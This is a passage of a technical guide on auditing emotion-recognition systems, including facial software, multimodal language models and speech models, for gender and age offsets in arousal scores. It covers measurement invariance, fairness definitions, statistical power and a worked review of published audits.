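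Suppose younger speakers in a sample have a true average arousal of 0.60, older speakers have one of 0.45, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.74. An unbiased system will produce two parallel lines, each with a slope of 0.74, and the younger speakers' line will be 0.26 × 0.15 = 0.039 higher. An auditor could easily take that for age bias. The gap in mean error, meanwhile, is zero. For any pair of parallel lines with slope $\beta$, the two results are linked by

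$$\text{gap in mean error} = \gamma - (1 - \beta)(\bar{y}_1 - \bar{y}_2)$$

where $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$ are the groups' average reference scores.

A slope below 1 can come from the system as well as from noise, because some systems compress the scale and give nearly everyone a middling score. Suppose the true slope is 0.4 for both women and men, the intercepts are equal, and true arousal averages 0.05 higher for the women in the sample. Women and men with the same true arousal then get the same expected score, but the women's average score is only 0.02 higher than the men's, so the gap in mean error is −0.03. That gap correctly shows that the system understates the difference between the groups, but the cause is compression, which would shrink a difference between any two groups.

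To tell noise from compression, the auditor can estimate the reliability $r$ from the disagreement among raters, then remove the distortion before running the regression. This means replacing each reference score with $r y_i + (1 - r)\bar{y}_g$, where $\bar{y}_g$ is the average reference score of that person's group. In the age example, this returns the slope to 1 and the intercept difference to 0. The auditor should estimate $r$ separately for each group. If $r$ is 0.80 for younger speakers and 0.65 for older ones, a perfect system will show slopes of 0.80 and 0.65 without the correction, which looks like a bias that grows with intensity.

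### Levels of measurement invariance

Psychologists ask similar questions about questionnaires. They usually test measurement invariance with confirmatory factor analysis, which treats each item as an imperfect indicator of something unobserved, such as depression. For facial coding software, the items could be the scores for several action units, and the unobserved variable the strength of a happy expression. The score of person $i$ on item $j$ is

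$$x_{ij} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the person's true level and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is how much the item's score rises per unit of the true level in group $g$, and the intercept $\tau_{jg}$ is the expected score when $\eta_i$ is zero. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, an analysis of a depression questionnaire, defines $\eta_i = 0$ as the average true level.

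*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which applies the method to a European survey of values, describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- **Configural invariance** means that the same items measure the same thing in every group. It would fail if raised cheeks indicated happiness in young faces but the software's cheek score mostly reflected wrinkles in older ones.
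- **Metric invariance** adds equal loadings, so that a one-unit rise in true intensity has the same effect on an item in every group. Researchers can then compare relationships, for instance whether smiling rises equally with reported enjoyment among women and men.
- **Scalar invariance** adds equal intercepts. Only then can researchers compare averages.

The reason averages need scalar invariance is clear from the difference between two groups' average scores on an item when the loadings are equal:

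$$\bar{x}_w - \bar{x}_m = (\tau_w - \tau_m) + \lambda(\bar{\eta}_w - \bar{\eta}_m)$$

Unequal intercepts therefore distort the comparison just as unequal offsets do. Suppose software scores a heavy brow as slightly lowered, adding 0.05 to every man's brow score. If men and women are equally angry, the men's average will still be 0.05 higher. This wouldn't affect a study of how each person's brow changes during a conversation, because the constant cancels out when a person's scores are compared with each other. According to *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning*, scalar invariance fails in questionnaires when a norm in one group leads its members to give systematically higher or lower ratings. The software itself can cause such a shift in automated scoring.

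Factor analysis needs several items, but many emotion systems return a single number. Tay and colleagues therefore replace the unobserved variable with the reference score, which gives the regression above. A difference in slope between groups corresponds to a failure of metric invariance, and a difference in intercept to a failure of scalar invariance. An auditor needs a reference even when the software scores several action units. If the software overrates every action unit on women's faces in proportion to that unit's loading, the factor model can't distinguish this from women being more expressive.

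### Testing facial software for invariance

In *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) tested two widely used programs, the commercial FaceReader and the open-source DeepFace. They took posed photographs from two collections of Western faces and two of Taiwanese faces, all shot in good light against plain backgrounds. To make the groups comparable, they kept only frontal photographs on which at least 90% of human raters agreed about the main emotion. Too few fearful and disgusted faces remained, so the comparison covered happiness, sadness, anger and surprise. They then counted how often each program chose the same emotion as the raters.

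| Groups compared | FaceReader | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Western / Taiwanese faces | 99.6% / 89.0% | 87.1% / 76.5% |
| Women / men | 92.9% / 92.4% | 79.9% / 80.5% |
| Young / older adults (Taiwanese faces only) | 91.8% / 77.3% | 79.9% / 61.0% |

FaceReader did worse on the Taiwanese faces than on the Western ones, even though Li and colleagues used its model for East Asian people. The difference was mostly in negative emotions. FaceReader recognised every sad Western face but only 59% of the sad Taiwanese ones, while for happy faces the figures were 100% and 96%.

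The age difference is large but less certain. It is based on fewer than 90 photographs of older people, including 12 angry and 7 sad ones. The older group also had a larger share of angry faces, which both programs classified less accurately. If the older group had the same mix of emotions as the young group, FaceReader's accuracy on it would be about 81%, and the difference would fall from 14.5 points to about 11. FaceReader has a separate model for elderly people, which Li and colleagues did not use.

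The nearly equal results for women and men don't rule out a gender offset, since the system in the invented example had an offset despite equal accuracy. They also don't rule out differences for particular emotions. In one of the Taiwanese collections, FaceReader recognised sadness in 19 of the 23 sad women but only 5 of the 11 sad men. Li and colleagues treat unequal accuracy as a violation of invariance, and Tay and colleagues would also count it as measurement bias. But accuracy doesn't measure intercepts, so the study doesn't establish whether any group's scores are too high or too low.

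An audit of gender or age could keep most of this design, including photographs taken under similar conditions and separate results for each emotion, but it should measure signed errors instead of marking answers right or wrong. The Taiwanese collections would suit this well because their raters judged the intensity of each emotion, and Li and colleagues converted those ratings into categories. The audit would have to drop the 90% agreement rule, which favours strong, unmistakable expressions and would hide a bias that affects only faint ones.

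### Definitions of fairness for numerical scores

Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of a fair score, and some of them conflict with measurement invariance. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, study two. Statistical parity requires the scores to have the same distribution in every group. For any threshold $z$, the share of people who score at least $z$ must be the same:

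$$P(s \ge z \mid g) = P(s \ge z)$$

Bounded group loss instead requires the average error in every group to stay below a fixed limit. Errors are usually squared or otherwise made unsigned before averaging. The averages don't have to be equal, so developers have no reason to make a system worse for one group just to match another. Gursoy and Kakadiaris go further and require signed errors to have the same distribution in every group.

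Measurement invariance requires people with the same true level to have the same expected score, whatever their group. It is weaker than what *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) calls separation, which requires the whole distribution of their scores to be the same across groups. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020) notes that separation is generally impossible to compute directly for continuous scores. Measurement invariance concerns only average scores, so a regression can test it.

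The definitions give different results when the groups' true intensities differ. Suppose women's true average arousal is 0.55 and men's is 0.50, with the same spread, and four systems score both groups. The first three make random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 for both groups. The fourth makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 for women and 0.20 for men.

| System | Average score, women / men | Mean squared error, women / men | Gap in mean error |
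|---|---|---|---|
| Adds no offset | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.0225 / 0.0225 | 0 |
| Shifts both averages to 0.525 | 0.525 / 0.525 | 0.0231 / 0.0231 | −0.05 |
| Scores women 0.1 too high and men 0.1 too low | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.0325 / 0.0325 | +0.20 |
| Adds no offset but is noisier for men | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.0100 / 0.0400 | 0 |

Only the second system satisfies statistical parity, and it does so by removing a real difference between the groups. The third system has by far the largest bias, but its squared errors are equal for both groups and would meet a limit of 0.035. The fourth system would exceed that limit for men, even though its average scores are correct for both groups.

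A system that measures emotional intensity should give groups the same expected score when their true intensity is the same, so that average scores differ between groups only when true intensity does. It is also useful to limit squared error, because a system that is very noisy for older people serves them badly even if its errors average out. Statistical parity is a sensible test of measurement only when there is good reason to believe that the groups are equally expressive, for example because the recordings are edited versions of the same performances.

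Even with an unbiased system, women and men with the same score can have different average levels of emotion. Suppose true levels in the example have a standard deviation of 0.15 within each group, the same as the first system's random errors. The best estimate of a person's true level is then halfway between their score and their group's average, so a score of 0.60 gives an estimate of 0.575 for a woman and 0.55 for a man. This violates the requirement that people with the same score have the same distribution of true outcomes, which *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* calls sufficiency. A developer could restore sufficiency here by moving each person's score towards the average for their gender, but women and men with the same true level would then get different scores on average.

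## A worked audit of multimodal language models

Licht's study is a useful template for an audit because it applies the same procedure to acted and natural speech, and because its two versions reach different conclusions about gender. In the first version, from December 2025, Licht found little or no gender bias in the scores of acted clips. For the April 2026 revision, he calculated signed errors and found that the models scored women higher than men relative to the human ratings.

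### Clips, models and prompts

The acted clips are the 624 RAVDESS recordings of 12 actors. The natural speech comes from question time in the Canadian House of Commons. Of the 635 English-language segments that Cochrane and colleagues used, 595 could still be downloaded, and 314 of these became the test set.

The revision covers two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, and several open models from the Qwen Omni series, including Qwen 2.5 Omni and the Instruct and Thinking variants of Qwen 3 Omni. The first version also included TowerVideo, another family of open models. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, so the figures below are a better guide to the method than to how a current model would behave.

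The prompt defines arousal, and the model must answer with a single whole number. For the recordings of actors, the scale runs from 1 to 5, as it did for the human raters. For the parliamentary recordings, the human coders used a scale from 0 to 10, but the model's scale runs from 1 to 9 because Qwen 2.5 splits "10" into two tokens, which complicates the probability-weighted rating. The parliamentary prompt also includes an instruction to concentrate on the main speaker and ignore background noise and movement.

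In the main comparison, three rated example clips precede the clip to be scored. They come from speakers outside the test set and have a low, a middling and a high average rating, rounded to whole numbers. Without these examples, Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B scored the actors far too low, with a root mean squared error of 1.98 points on the five-point scale. With them, the error fell to 0.69 points, while the correlation with the human ratings went from 0.64 to 0.61. The examples corrected the overall level of the model's scores without improving how it ranked the clips.

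Giving a model examples doesn't always correct its average score. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), a Gemini model rated videos at 2.66 on average, while people rated them at 3.51. This downward shift was hard to remove with examples, and asking the model to reason step by step made it worse. An MPE therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt and set of examples. A shift that affects everyone equally leaves the gender gap unchanged, but the examples could also shift women's and men's scores by different amounts. Three examples cannot include equal numbers of women and men, so four or six would be a better choice for an audit.

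### Accuracy with actors and in parliament

The best models' scores correlate with the human ratings at about 0.7 for the actors, but the highest correlation in parliament is 0.456. Noise in the parliamentary ratings explains little of this gap. Their averages have a reliability of 0.831, and correcting for the noise raises the correlation only to 0.50. A narrower range of arousal may explain more, because most of the parliamentary ratings lie between 4 and 6.5 on the nine-point scale, which leaves less variation for a model to track.

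Licht also tested whether background distractions or model size could explain the poor performance in parliament. For 150 of the clips, he filtered the background noise and painted everything except the speaker white, but the correlations did not improve consistently. With three examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.483 to 0.492, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.493 to 0.448. An audio model with 24 billion parameters did no better than Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B on the same soundtracks. The cause remains unknown.

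The narrow range of ratings also makes the root mean squared error a poor guide. With three examples, the small TowerVideo 2B had an error of 0.98 points on the parliamentary speeches, compared with 1.33 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But TowerVideo's scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.14, compared with 0.43 for Gemini's. TowerVideo's error was low because it gave nearly every speech a middling score and most of the ratings were also in that range.

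### Average errors for women and men

All figures from here on use the 0–1 scale.

| Clips | Model | Women's MPE minus men's |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Lowest and highest among the models | +0.002 to +0.080 |
| Parliament | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.031 |
| Parliament | Four models: both Geminis and both versions of Qwen 3 Omni | +0.024 to +0.034 |
| Parliament | Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | −0.039 |

For the actors, every gap is positive, meaning that women get higher scores on top of the 0.055 by which the human raters scored the actresses higher. Compression of the scale can't explain this, because it would make the gaps negative.

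The four positive gaps in parliament are not independent pieces of evidence, because all four models scored the same politicians and any bias in the human ratings affects every gap.

Comparing two models avoids this problem because the raters' bias affects both gaps equally and cancels when you subtract one gap from the other. The gap is 0.031 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −0.039 for Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B, so their biases differ by 0.070. Ignoring sampling error, at least one of the two models must have a gender bias of 0.035 or more in either direction. The same argument applies to the actors, where the largest and smallest gaps differ by 0.078. Neither comparison shows which model is biased.

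Licht also calculates how much of each group's mean squared error comes from its average error:

$$\text{bias share}_g = \frac{\text{MPE}_g^2}{\text{MSE}_g}$$

When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the actors, the square of its average error made up about 48% of the mean squared error for men and 17% for women. The model's root mean squared error for all the actors was 0.186. If it was about the same for both genders, the average error was roughly −0.186 × √0.48 = −0.13 for men and −0.186 × √0.17 = −0.08 for women, a gap of about 0.05.

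Average error accounts for little of the squared error in the parliamentary scores. The same model's average errors there are −0.061 for men and −0.030 for women, and its root mean squared error for all speakers is 0.166. Squaring each average error and dividing it by the square of 0.166 gives shares of about 14% for men and 3% for women. Removing each group's average error would eliminate almost half the squared error for the male actors, but would leave the scores of individual politicians nearly as inaccurate as before.

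### Why the first version missed the bias

In the first version, Licht compared model performance for women and men using the ordinary correlation, the rank correlation and the root mean squared error. A constant offset changes neither correlation, and the root mean squared error can be equal for both groups if a model has a larger average error for men but more scatter for women. On these measures, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B performed similarly for actors and actresses. Only TowerVideo 9B performed noticeably worse for men.

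For parliament, the first version did find a gender difference. With five examples in the prompt (three for TowerVideo), the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B and TowerVideo 9B agreed less well with the human ratings for women than for men. The signed errors in the revision show that, relative to the raters, Gemini scores women higher than men and Qwen scores women lower than men. Switching from one of these two models to the other could therefore reverse a finding about gender, even though the first version's measures had flagged the same problem in both.

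### Age

The first version also compared age groups in parliament. Gemini 2.5 Flash and TowerVideo 9B tended to do worse for the youngest politicians, those up to their mid-forties, than for older ones. Again, these measures don't show whether the models' scores were too high or too low.

In the revision, Licht regressed the average human ratings, and then each model's scores, on the speaker's age group, gender, party and whether they sat in opposition. Because all these regressions use the same speeches and variables, subtracting the coefficient for the human ratings from a model's coefficient gives the gap in mean error between groups, with the other variables held constant. For example, Gemini 3 Flash scored speakers aged 45–54 lower than those aged 24–44 by 0.756 points on the nine-point scale, while the human raters scored them lower by 0.327. The difference is −0.429 points, or −0.054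 on the 0–1 scale.

| Model | Women minus men | Ages 45–54 minus 24–44 | Ages 55–79 minus 24–44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.039 | −0.054 | −0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.039 | −0.030 | −0.024 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | +0.029 | −0.036 | −0.016 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | +0.025 | −0.036 | −0.023 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | −0.038 | −0.037 | −0.019 |

Relative to the youngest group, all five models score both older groups lower than the raters do. After adjusting for party, age and opposition status, the gender gaps remain close to the unadjusted ones, so differences between the women and men in these characteristics don't explain them. The regressions cover 325 speeches, slightly more than the 314 in the test set.

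The age gaps are uncertain. Licht gives a standard error for each coefficient, but the standard error of the difference between two coefficients also depends on how strongly the model's scores correlate with the ratings. If that correlation is 0.45, the standard error of the difference is about 0.023 for Gemini 3 Flash, and the 95% interval for the 45–54 group's gap is about −0.10 to −0.01. The other models' age gaps are about one to two standard errors from zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because these calculations treat every speech as independent, though several may come from the same politician.

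The gaps would also understate the models' age bias if the parliamentary coders underrated emotion in older faces, as the young raters did in the experiment that Fölster and colleagues review.

### The t-values and the number of actors

The t-values that Licht reports for the gender gaps are inflated, because they treat bootstrap averages as independent observations. For Qwen 3 Omni Instruct and the actors, t is 66. With $B$ resamples per gender, the result is roughly

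$$t_{\text{bootstrap}} \approx \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{SE}}\,\sqrt{B}$$

where SE is the standard error of the gap. With 120 resamples this multiplies the correct ratio by 11. Dividing 66 by 11 gives 6, close to the t-value of about 7 from an ordinary regression on the clips.

Even a t-value of 7 is too high, because the ordinary regression treats clips by the same actor as independent. With standard errors clustered by speaker, the t-value for Qwen 3 Omni Instruct is 2.4.

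You can use the two t-values to estimate how alike one actor's errors are. If every speaker has $k$ clips and the errors of two clips by the same speaker have correlation $\rho$, clustering multiplies the variance of the gap by

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

The drop from 7 to 2.4 means the standard error grew by a factor of about 2.9 and the variance by 8.5. With 52 clips per actor, the correlation $\rho$ is about 0.15. Even this modest correlation means the 624 clips provide only as much information as about 73 independent ones.

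With 12 speakers, a t-value has to exceed about 2.2 to be significant at the 5% level. Qwen 3 Omni Instruct's t-value of 2.4 barely passes, and with so few speakers its standard error is probably underestimated. For Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B, the clustered p-value is 0.185, so its gap could easily be due to the choice of actors.

A permutation test that shuffles the gender labels among speakers is a good alternative for a small cast. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used one in *VIBE* to study how audio language models respond to women's and men's voices. The averages in Licht's tables imply about seven women and five men among the test actors. There are 792 ways to divide 12 people into groups of seven and five, so an auditor could calculate the gap for each division and count how many gaps are at least as large as the real one. This requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, though 12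 actors still wouldn't be representative of speakers in general.

Licht reports clustered tests for the actors but not for parliament. Without clustering, the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash's parliamentary gap already runs from about −0.003 to 0.065. If each politician supplied three clips and $\rho$ were again 0.15, the variance would grow by a factor of 1.3 and the interval would widen to about −0.007 to 0.069. Politicians who speak often would widen it further. The parliamentary gaps are plausible estimates, but Licht's tests do not establish that they would recur with other politicians.

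### How many speakers an audit needs

The number of speakers limits an audit far more than the number of clips. To find out how many it needs, the auditor first averages each speaker's errors, then measures how much these averages vary among speakers of the same gender. In the actor clips their standard deviation is near 0.056. Call it $\sigma$, and let $\delta$ be the smallest gap the audit should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, each gender needs

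$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

speakers. With $\sigma$ = 0.056 and $\delta$ = 0.03, this is 15.68 × 0.003136 / 0.0009 = 54.6, or 55 women and 55 men.

With seven women and five men, the standard error of the gender gap is about 0.033. An audit this small has at best a 15% chance of detecting a gap of 0.03 and is likely to detect only gaps above about 0.09. The largest gap among the models was 0.080. Using all 24 RAVDESS actors would lower the detectable gap to about 0.064. The CREMA-D dataset, which Lin and colleagues used, is much better suited because it has 48 men and 43 women speaking the same 12 sentences. If its speakers vary as much as those in RAVDESS, an audit using it could detect a gap of about 0.033.

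Adding clips per speaker helps only up to a point. Suppose the errors of a single speaker's clips have a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging over 52 clips reduces the variance from these errors to 0.15² / 52 = 0.0004. The total variance is 0.0031, so lasting differences between speakers account for the other 0.0027. These variances give the following required numbers.

| Clips per speaker | Speakers per gender | Clips in total |
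|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 880 |
| 5 | 126 | 1,260 |
| 10 | 87 | 1,740 |
| 52 | 55 | 5,720 |

If human ratings are the main expense, it is cheapest to record many speakers with a few clips each. If speakers are hard to recruit, as older people often are, it makes sense to record more clips of each. But the audit would still need at least 48 speakers per gender, however many clips each one recorded.

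Showing that a system is acceptably fair takes a larger sample than detecting a bias. If the auditor passes a system only when the whole 95% interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03, the audit needs about 74 speakers per gender to give an unbiased system an 80% chance of passing. The spread of 0.056 comes from a few actors in a studio, so all these numbers are rough. A pilot with 20 or 30 speakers from the intended setting would give a better estimate of the spread.

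### Newer models

No one appears to have published a comparable audit of signed intensity errors in newer models. The closest is *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026), which tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live and ten open speech encoders. Its test speech was synthesised from 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten styles, such as angry, calm and excited. The voices cover two genders, three age bands and four accents. The study measures accuracy and whether a model's responses change with the voice, so it doesn't show whether intensity scores are too high for women or older people.

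The recordings would still suit an intensity audit. An auditor could ask a model to rate the arousal of every clip, then compare the ratings across voices that speak the same sentence in the same style. But the synthesiser may produce a stronger "angry" in some voices than in others. Shamsaie and Modarressi had people check the style on an 8% sample, and agreement was good (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but people can recognise anger in two voices without judging it equally strong. With 12 voices per gender, the set would also be no better than RAVDESS at detecting small gaps if the voices vary as much as real actors.

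Other recent work uses too few speakers to show a difference between women and men. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares Gemini's arousal scores with those of an acoustic model on 51 segments of a single speech in the German parliament.

Newer models could be more accurate and still have as large a gender gap. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* finds that giving speech models more than one kind of input often improves their recognition of emotions without consistently narrowing the gender gap in accuracy. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, found that more accurate labels also don't reliably produce better estimates when researchers use them in a statistical analysis. They gave six open models the same videos in different forms, such as a transcript, sampled frames with sound, or the video itself. In an analysis of news videos, the form with the most accurate labels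 produced the regression coefficient closest to the human-coded one in only 17 of 42 comparisons. An auditor choosing between two versions of a system therefore has to measure the gender gap in both.

### Checklist for repeating the audit

- Set the largest tolerable gap before scoring anything, then calculate the number of speakers from a pilot. Report the number of women and men as well as the number of clips, and check that the two groups have similar ages. Keep anyone who appears in the prompt's examples out of the test set.

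- Have everyone speak the same sentences if possible. With natural speech, record the topic, setting and speaker's role so that the analysis can hold them constant. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of speech models as judges, fits a separate baseline for each speaker and each text. The same model works here with the signed error as the outcome and gender as the predictor.

- Give the system its input in exactly the form the final study or product will use. Pipal and colleagues found that removing the sound greatly reduced accuracy on some tasks and barely affected others, so a gap measured on video may not hold for audio alone.

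- Try several prompts. Licht reports results for only one wording per task, which leaves open how much of each gap depends on it. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes evidence that multimodal models are highly sensitive to the language of the prompt and the order of the answer options. Vary both, and swap the women and men in the examples. If the gap changes sign between reasonable prompts, report the range and not just the average.

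- Score a sample of clips several times. When Licht did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a clip's scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points on the nine-point scale, or 0.025 on the 0–1 scale. If these variations are independent, they add only about 0.003 to the standard error of a gap between two groups of 150 clips. A change of model version is a bigger risk, so record the exact version and repeat the audit whenever the provider updates it.

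- Report the signed gap with a 95% interval from a bootstrap over speakers. Do the same for each age group, and for older women and older men separately if there are enough of them.

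## Scores computed from the voice

Arousal scores from speech models can reflect a speaker's anatomy instead of their arousal, because both affect the same properties of the voice. Aroused speakers usually push air out with more pressure and tense the muscles of the larynx. The tension stretches the vocal folds, which vibrate faster and raise the pitch. The extra pressure makes the voice louder. It also makes the folds close more abruptly, which adds high-frequency energy and makes the voice sound sharper.

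The starting point for these changes depends on anatomy. Men's vocal folds are longer and thicker on average, so they vibrate more slowly. *What the voice reveals* (2026), a white paper by the German company audEERING on its voice analysis software, gives an average pitch of 85–155 Hz (vibrations per second) for men and 165–255 Hz for women. Women also have shorter vocal tracts, which resonate at higher frequencies. A calm woman's voice can therefore resemble an excited man's in both pitch and resonance. Breathiness has the opposite effect because it weakens the high frequencies. Women's voices tend to be breathier, so a model that relied mainly on those frequencies could score women too low.

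Loudness depends less on anatomy, but it also varies with the microphone and the speaker's distance from it, so some models discard it. Wagner and colleagues rescale every clip to the same overall level before their networks process it. This leaves pitch and tone of voice, the cues that anatomy affects most.

### Absolute pitch and change in pitch

Suppose a woman whose usual pitch is 200 Hz speaks calmly at 200 Hz, and a man whose usual pitch is 110 Hz speaks with moderate excitement at 150 Hz. Raters put her arousal at 0.30 and his at 0.55. A simple scorer starts at 0.30 and adds 0.05 for every semitone by which the pitch $f$ exceeds a baseline $f_0$. A doubling of pitch is 12 semitones, so the score is

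$$s = 0.30 + 0.05 \times 12\log_2\frac{f}{f_0}$$

The result depends on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Calm woman | Moderately aroused man |
|---|---|---|
| 150 Hz for everyone | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Each speaker's usual pitch | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Human raters, for comparison | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The scorer gives the calm woman a much higher score than the aroused man when it uses a single baseline for all speakers. Using a separate baseline for each speaker brings its scores close to the raters' scores, but this requires a calm recording of each speaker.

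Measuring the change in hertz instead of semitones would introduce another bias. The man's rise of 5.4 semitones is 40 Hz. The same rise in semitones would take the woman 73 Hz higher, from 200 to 273 Hz, so her score would increase almost twice as much as his. Women and men would get equal scores when calm, and the gap between them would grow with arousal.

### How much of the offset training removes

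A trained model has no fixed rule like this one. It learns from the data how much weight to give pitch, and the mix of women and men in the training set affects that weight. The effect is easy to calculate for a linear model whose only input is pitch. Assume that women and men are equally aroused on average, that women's pitch is $D$ semitones higher, and that women supply a share $p$ of the training clips. Fitting the model by least squares then produces

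$$\text{gap in mean error} = \frac{k\,\sigma_a^2\,D}{k^2\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_v^2 + p(1-p)D^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of semitones by which pitch rises per unit of arousal, $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of arousal, and $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of usual pitch among speakers of the same gender. If $k = 20$, which matches the scorer above, $\sigma_a = 0.15$, $\sigma_v = 2.5$ and $D = 10$, a model trained only on men would score women 0.30 higher than equally aroused men. The gap would fall to 0.15 with 18% women in the training set and to 0.11 with equal numbers of women and men.

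Balanced training data therefore reduce the offset, but removing it requires information about the speaker. Resonance reflects the length of the vocal tract, so a network that receives the whole sound can learn that a 200 Hz voice from a short vocal tract probably belongs to a woman speaking normally. Training reinforces this correction if the labels are unbiased.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that speech models may learn speaker identity and tone instead of general emotional cues. They propose testing each model twice, once with clips split at random and once with speakers who are absent from the training data. An audit of offsets also needs both tests, because a model that has memorised each speaker's usual pitch could show no gender gap for those speakers and a large one for new speakers.

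### Tracing the 0.234 difference for women's arousal

*Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition* (Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues, 2019) reports that the concordance for arousal scores was 0.234 lower for women than for men. The scores came from a small network trained from scratch on version 1.3 of MSP-Podcast. Women supplied 18% of the training clips but 67% of the test clips. The network's input was a set of coefficients that summarise the sound spectrum, without the one that carries overall energy. Several later papers repeat the 0.234 figure. Wagner and colleagues cite it correctly, but *EMOVOME* (Gómez-Zaragozá, del Amor and colleagues, 2024) wrongly attributes it to pre-trained models.

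Several kinds of error could produce the 0.234 difference in accuracy. Suppose the scores and ratings both have standard deviations of 0.15, and the men's scores are right on average, with a concordance of 0.75. The women's concordance would drop to 0.516 if their scores were on average 0.14 too high or too low, or if they were right on average but correlated with the ratings at only 0.516.

Gorrostieta and colleagues also divided arousal into low and high and compared recall for women and men. Their summary measure adds the signed differences in recall for the two classes. If a model scores women too high, it correctly identifies more of their high-arousal clips and fewer of their low-arousal ones, so the two differences have opposite signs and offset each other. The sum for the test set was −0.067. Reporting the two differences separately would have given a clue to the direction of any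 bias.

Gorrostieta and colleagues suggest two likely causes: too few women in the training data and features better suited to low voices. A voice contains energy at multiples of its pitch. The researchers reduced the recordings to telephone quality, which keeps frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, so a 100 Hz voice has 40 multiples and a 200 Hz voice has only 20. With fewer multiples to work from, the features describe the resonances of a high voice less precisely. That would mainly add random error to women's scores, while the shortage of women in the training data could also create an offset, as in the pitch example.

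### Smaller differences in later networks

By 2023 the difference in accuracy had almost disappeared. Wagner and colleagues tested eight networks on a later version of MSP-Podcast and on IEMOCAP, a set of dialogues between ten actors. For arousal, concordance for women and men never differed by more than 0.028, but for dominance the difference reached 0.085. For valence, most networks were more accurate for women.

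Pre-training on large amounts of unlabelled speech probably doesn't explain the improvement in arousal. One of the eight networks had no pre-training, and its concordance on MSP-Podcast was only 0.018 lower for women. A more likely reason is the newer version of the dataset, which has different training and test clips, although the networks and their input also changed.

These results again measure accuracy, so they don't rule out an offset large enough to matter in practice. With standard deviations of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.75, scoring women 0.031 too high, the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap in parliament, would lower their concordance by only 0.016, and an offset of 0.042 would lower it by 0.028. Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that the networks are fair to gender groups therefore doesn't extend to average scores.

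Accuracy also varied a good deal between individuals. Among the 19 people with more than 200 test clips, every network had a low concordance for at least one speaker, and the difficult speakers were largely the same across networks. This is another reason to include many speakers in an audit.

### Tests that look for shifts

Derington and colleagues ran a suite of 2,029 tests on eleven speech models, including models by Wagner and colleagues. Some of the tests measure shifts in average scores, but the gender tests do not. The table lists the fairness tests for arousal, dominance and valence.

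| Groups compared | Measure | Largest difference allowed | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 accents | Average score | 0.075 | Shift |
| 6 languages | Average score | 0.03 | Shift |
| 8 languages, with positive, neutral or negative wording | Change in average score | 0.025 | Shift caused by wording |
| Women and men | Concordance | 0.075 | Accuracy |
| Speakers with low, medium and high voices | Concordance | 0.1 | Accuracy |

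Other tests divide the scale into four equal ranges. For accents and languages they compare the share of scores in each range, which also detects shifts. For gender and pitch they compare recall and precision, where precision is the share of clips scored in a range that belong there. These are measures of accuracy, but together they can reveal a shift, because

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{number of clips scored in the range}}{\text{number of clips that belong in the range}}$$

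Suppose 40 women's clips and 40 men's clips belong in the arousal range from 0.50 to 0.75. If the model's recall is 0.90 and its precision 0.67 for women, it has put about 54 of their clips in that range. If its recall is 0.60 and its precision 0.89 for men, it has put only about 27 of theirs there. If most of the men's clips it missed went to lower ranges, the model is scoring men lower than equally aroused women. An auditor can do this calculation for any report that gives recall and precision for each group and range.

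All eleven models passed at least 88% of the fairness tests for each kind of score. However, a high pass rate is weak evidence of fairness, partly because inaccurate models can pass easily. For example, a model that gives everyone a middling score treats women and men alike but measures very little. The model that passed the most tests, 98% on average, had a concordance of only 0.50 for arousal, tied for the lowest.

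The allowed differences are also generous, because each test compares a group with the whole dataset rather than with the other group. If the groups were equally large and women's average were 0.03 above the overall average, men's would be 0.03 below it, a gap of 0.06 between the two.

The WavLM model shows how little a shift affects concordance. Its arousal scores were too low overall, but its concordance was 0.61, close to the best model's 0.64. Tests that compare the distributions of scores and ratings did detect the shift. WavLM passed 65% of the accuracy tests for arousal, compared with 86% for the best model.

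Wording can also shift scores, even in a model that receives only sound. Derington and colleagues had speech synthesisers read positive, neutral and negative English text in a neutral tone. In the model that Wagner and colleagues released, negative wording lowered valence by 0.12 and positive wording raised it by 0.13. Arousal and dominance followed the same trend. If women and men in a sample talk about different subjects, part of the gap in their scores may come from the words.

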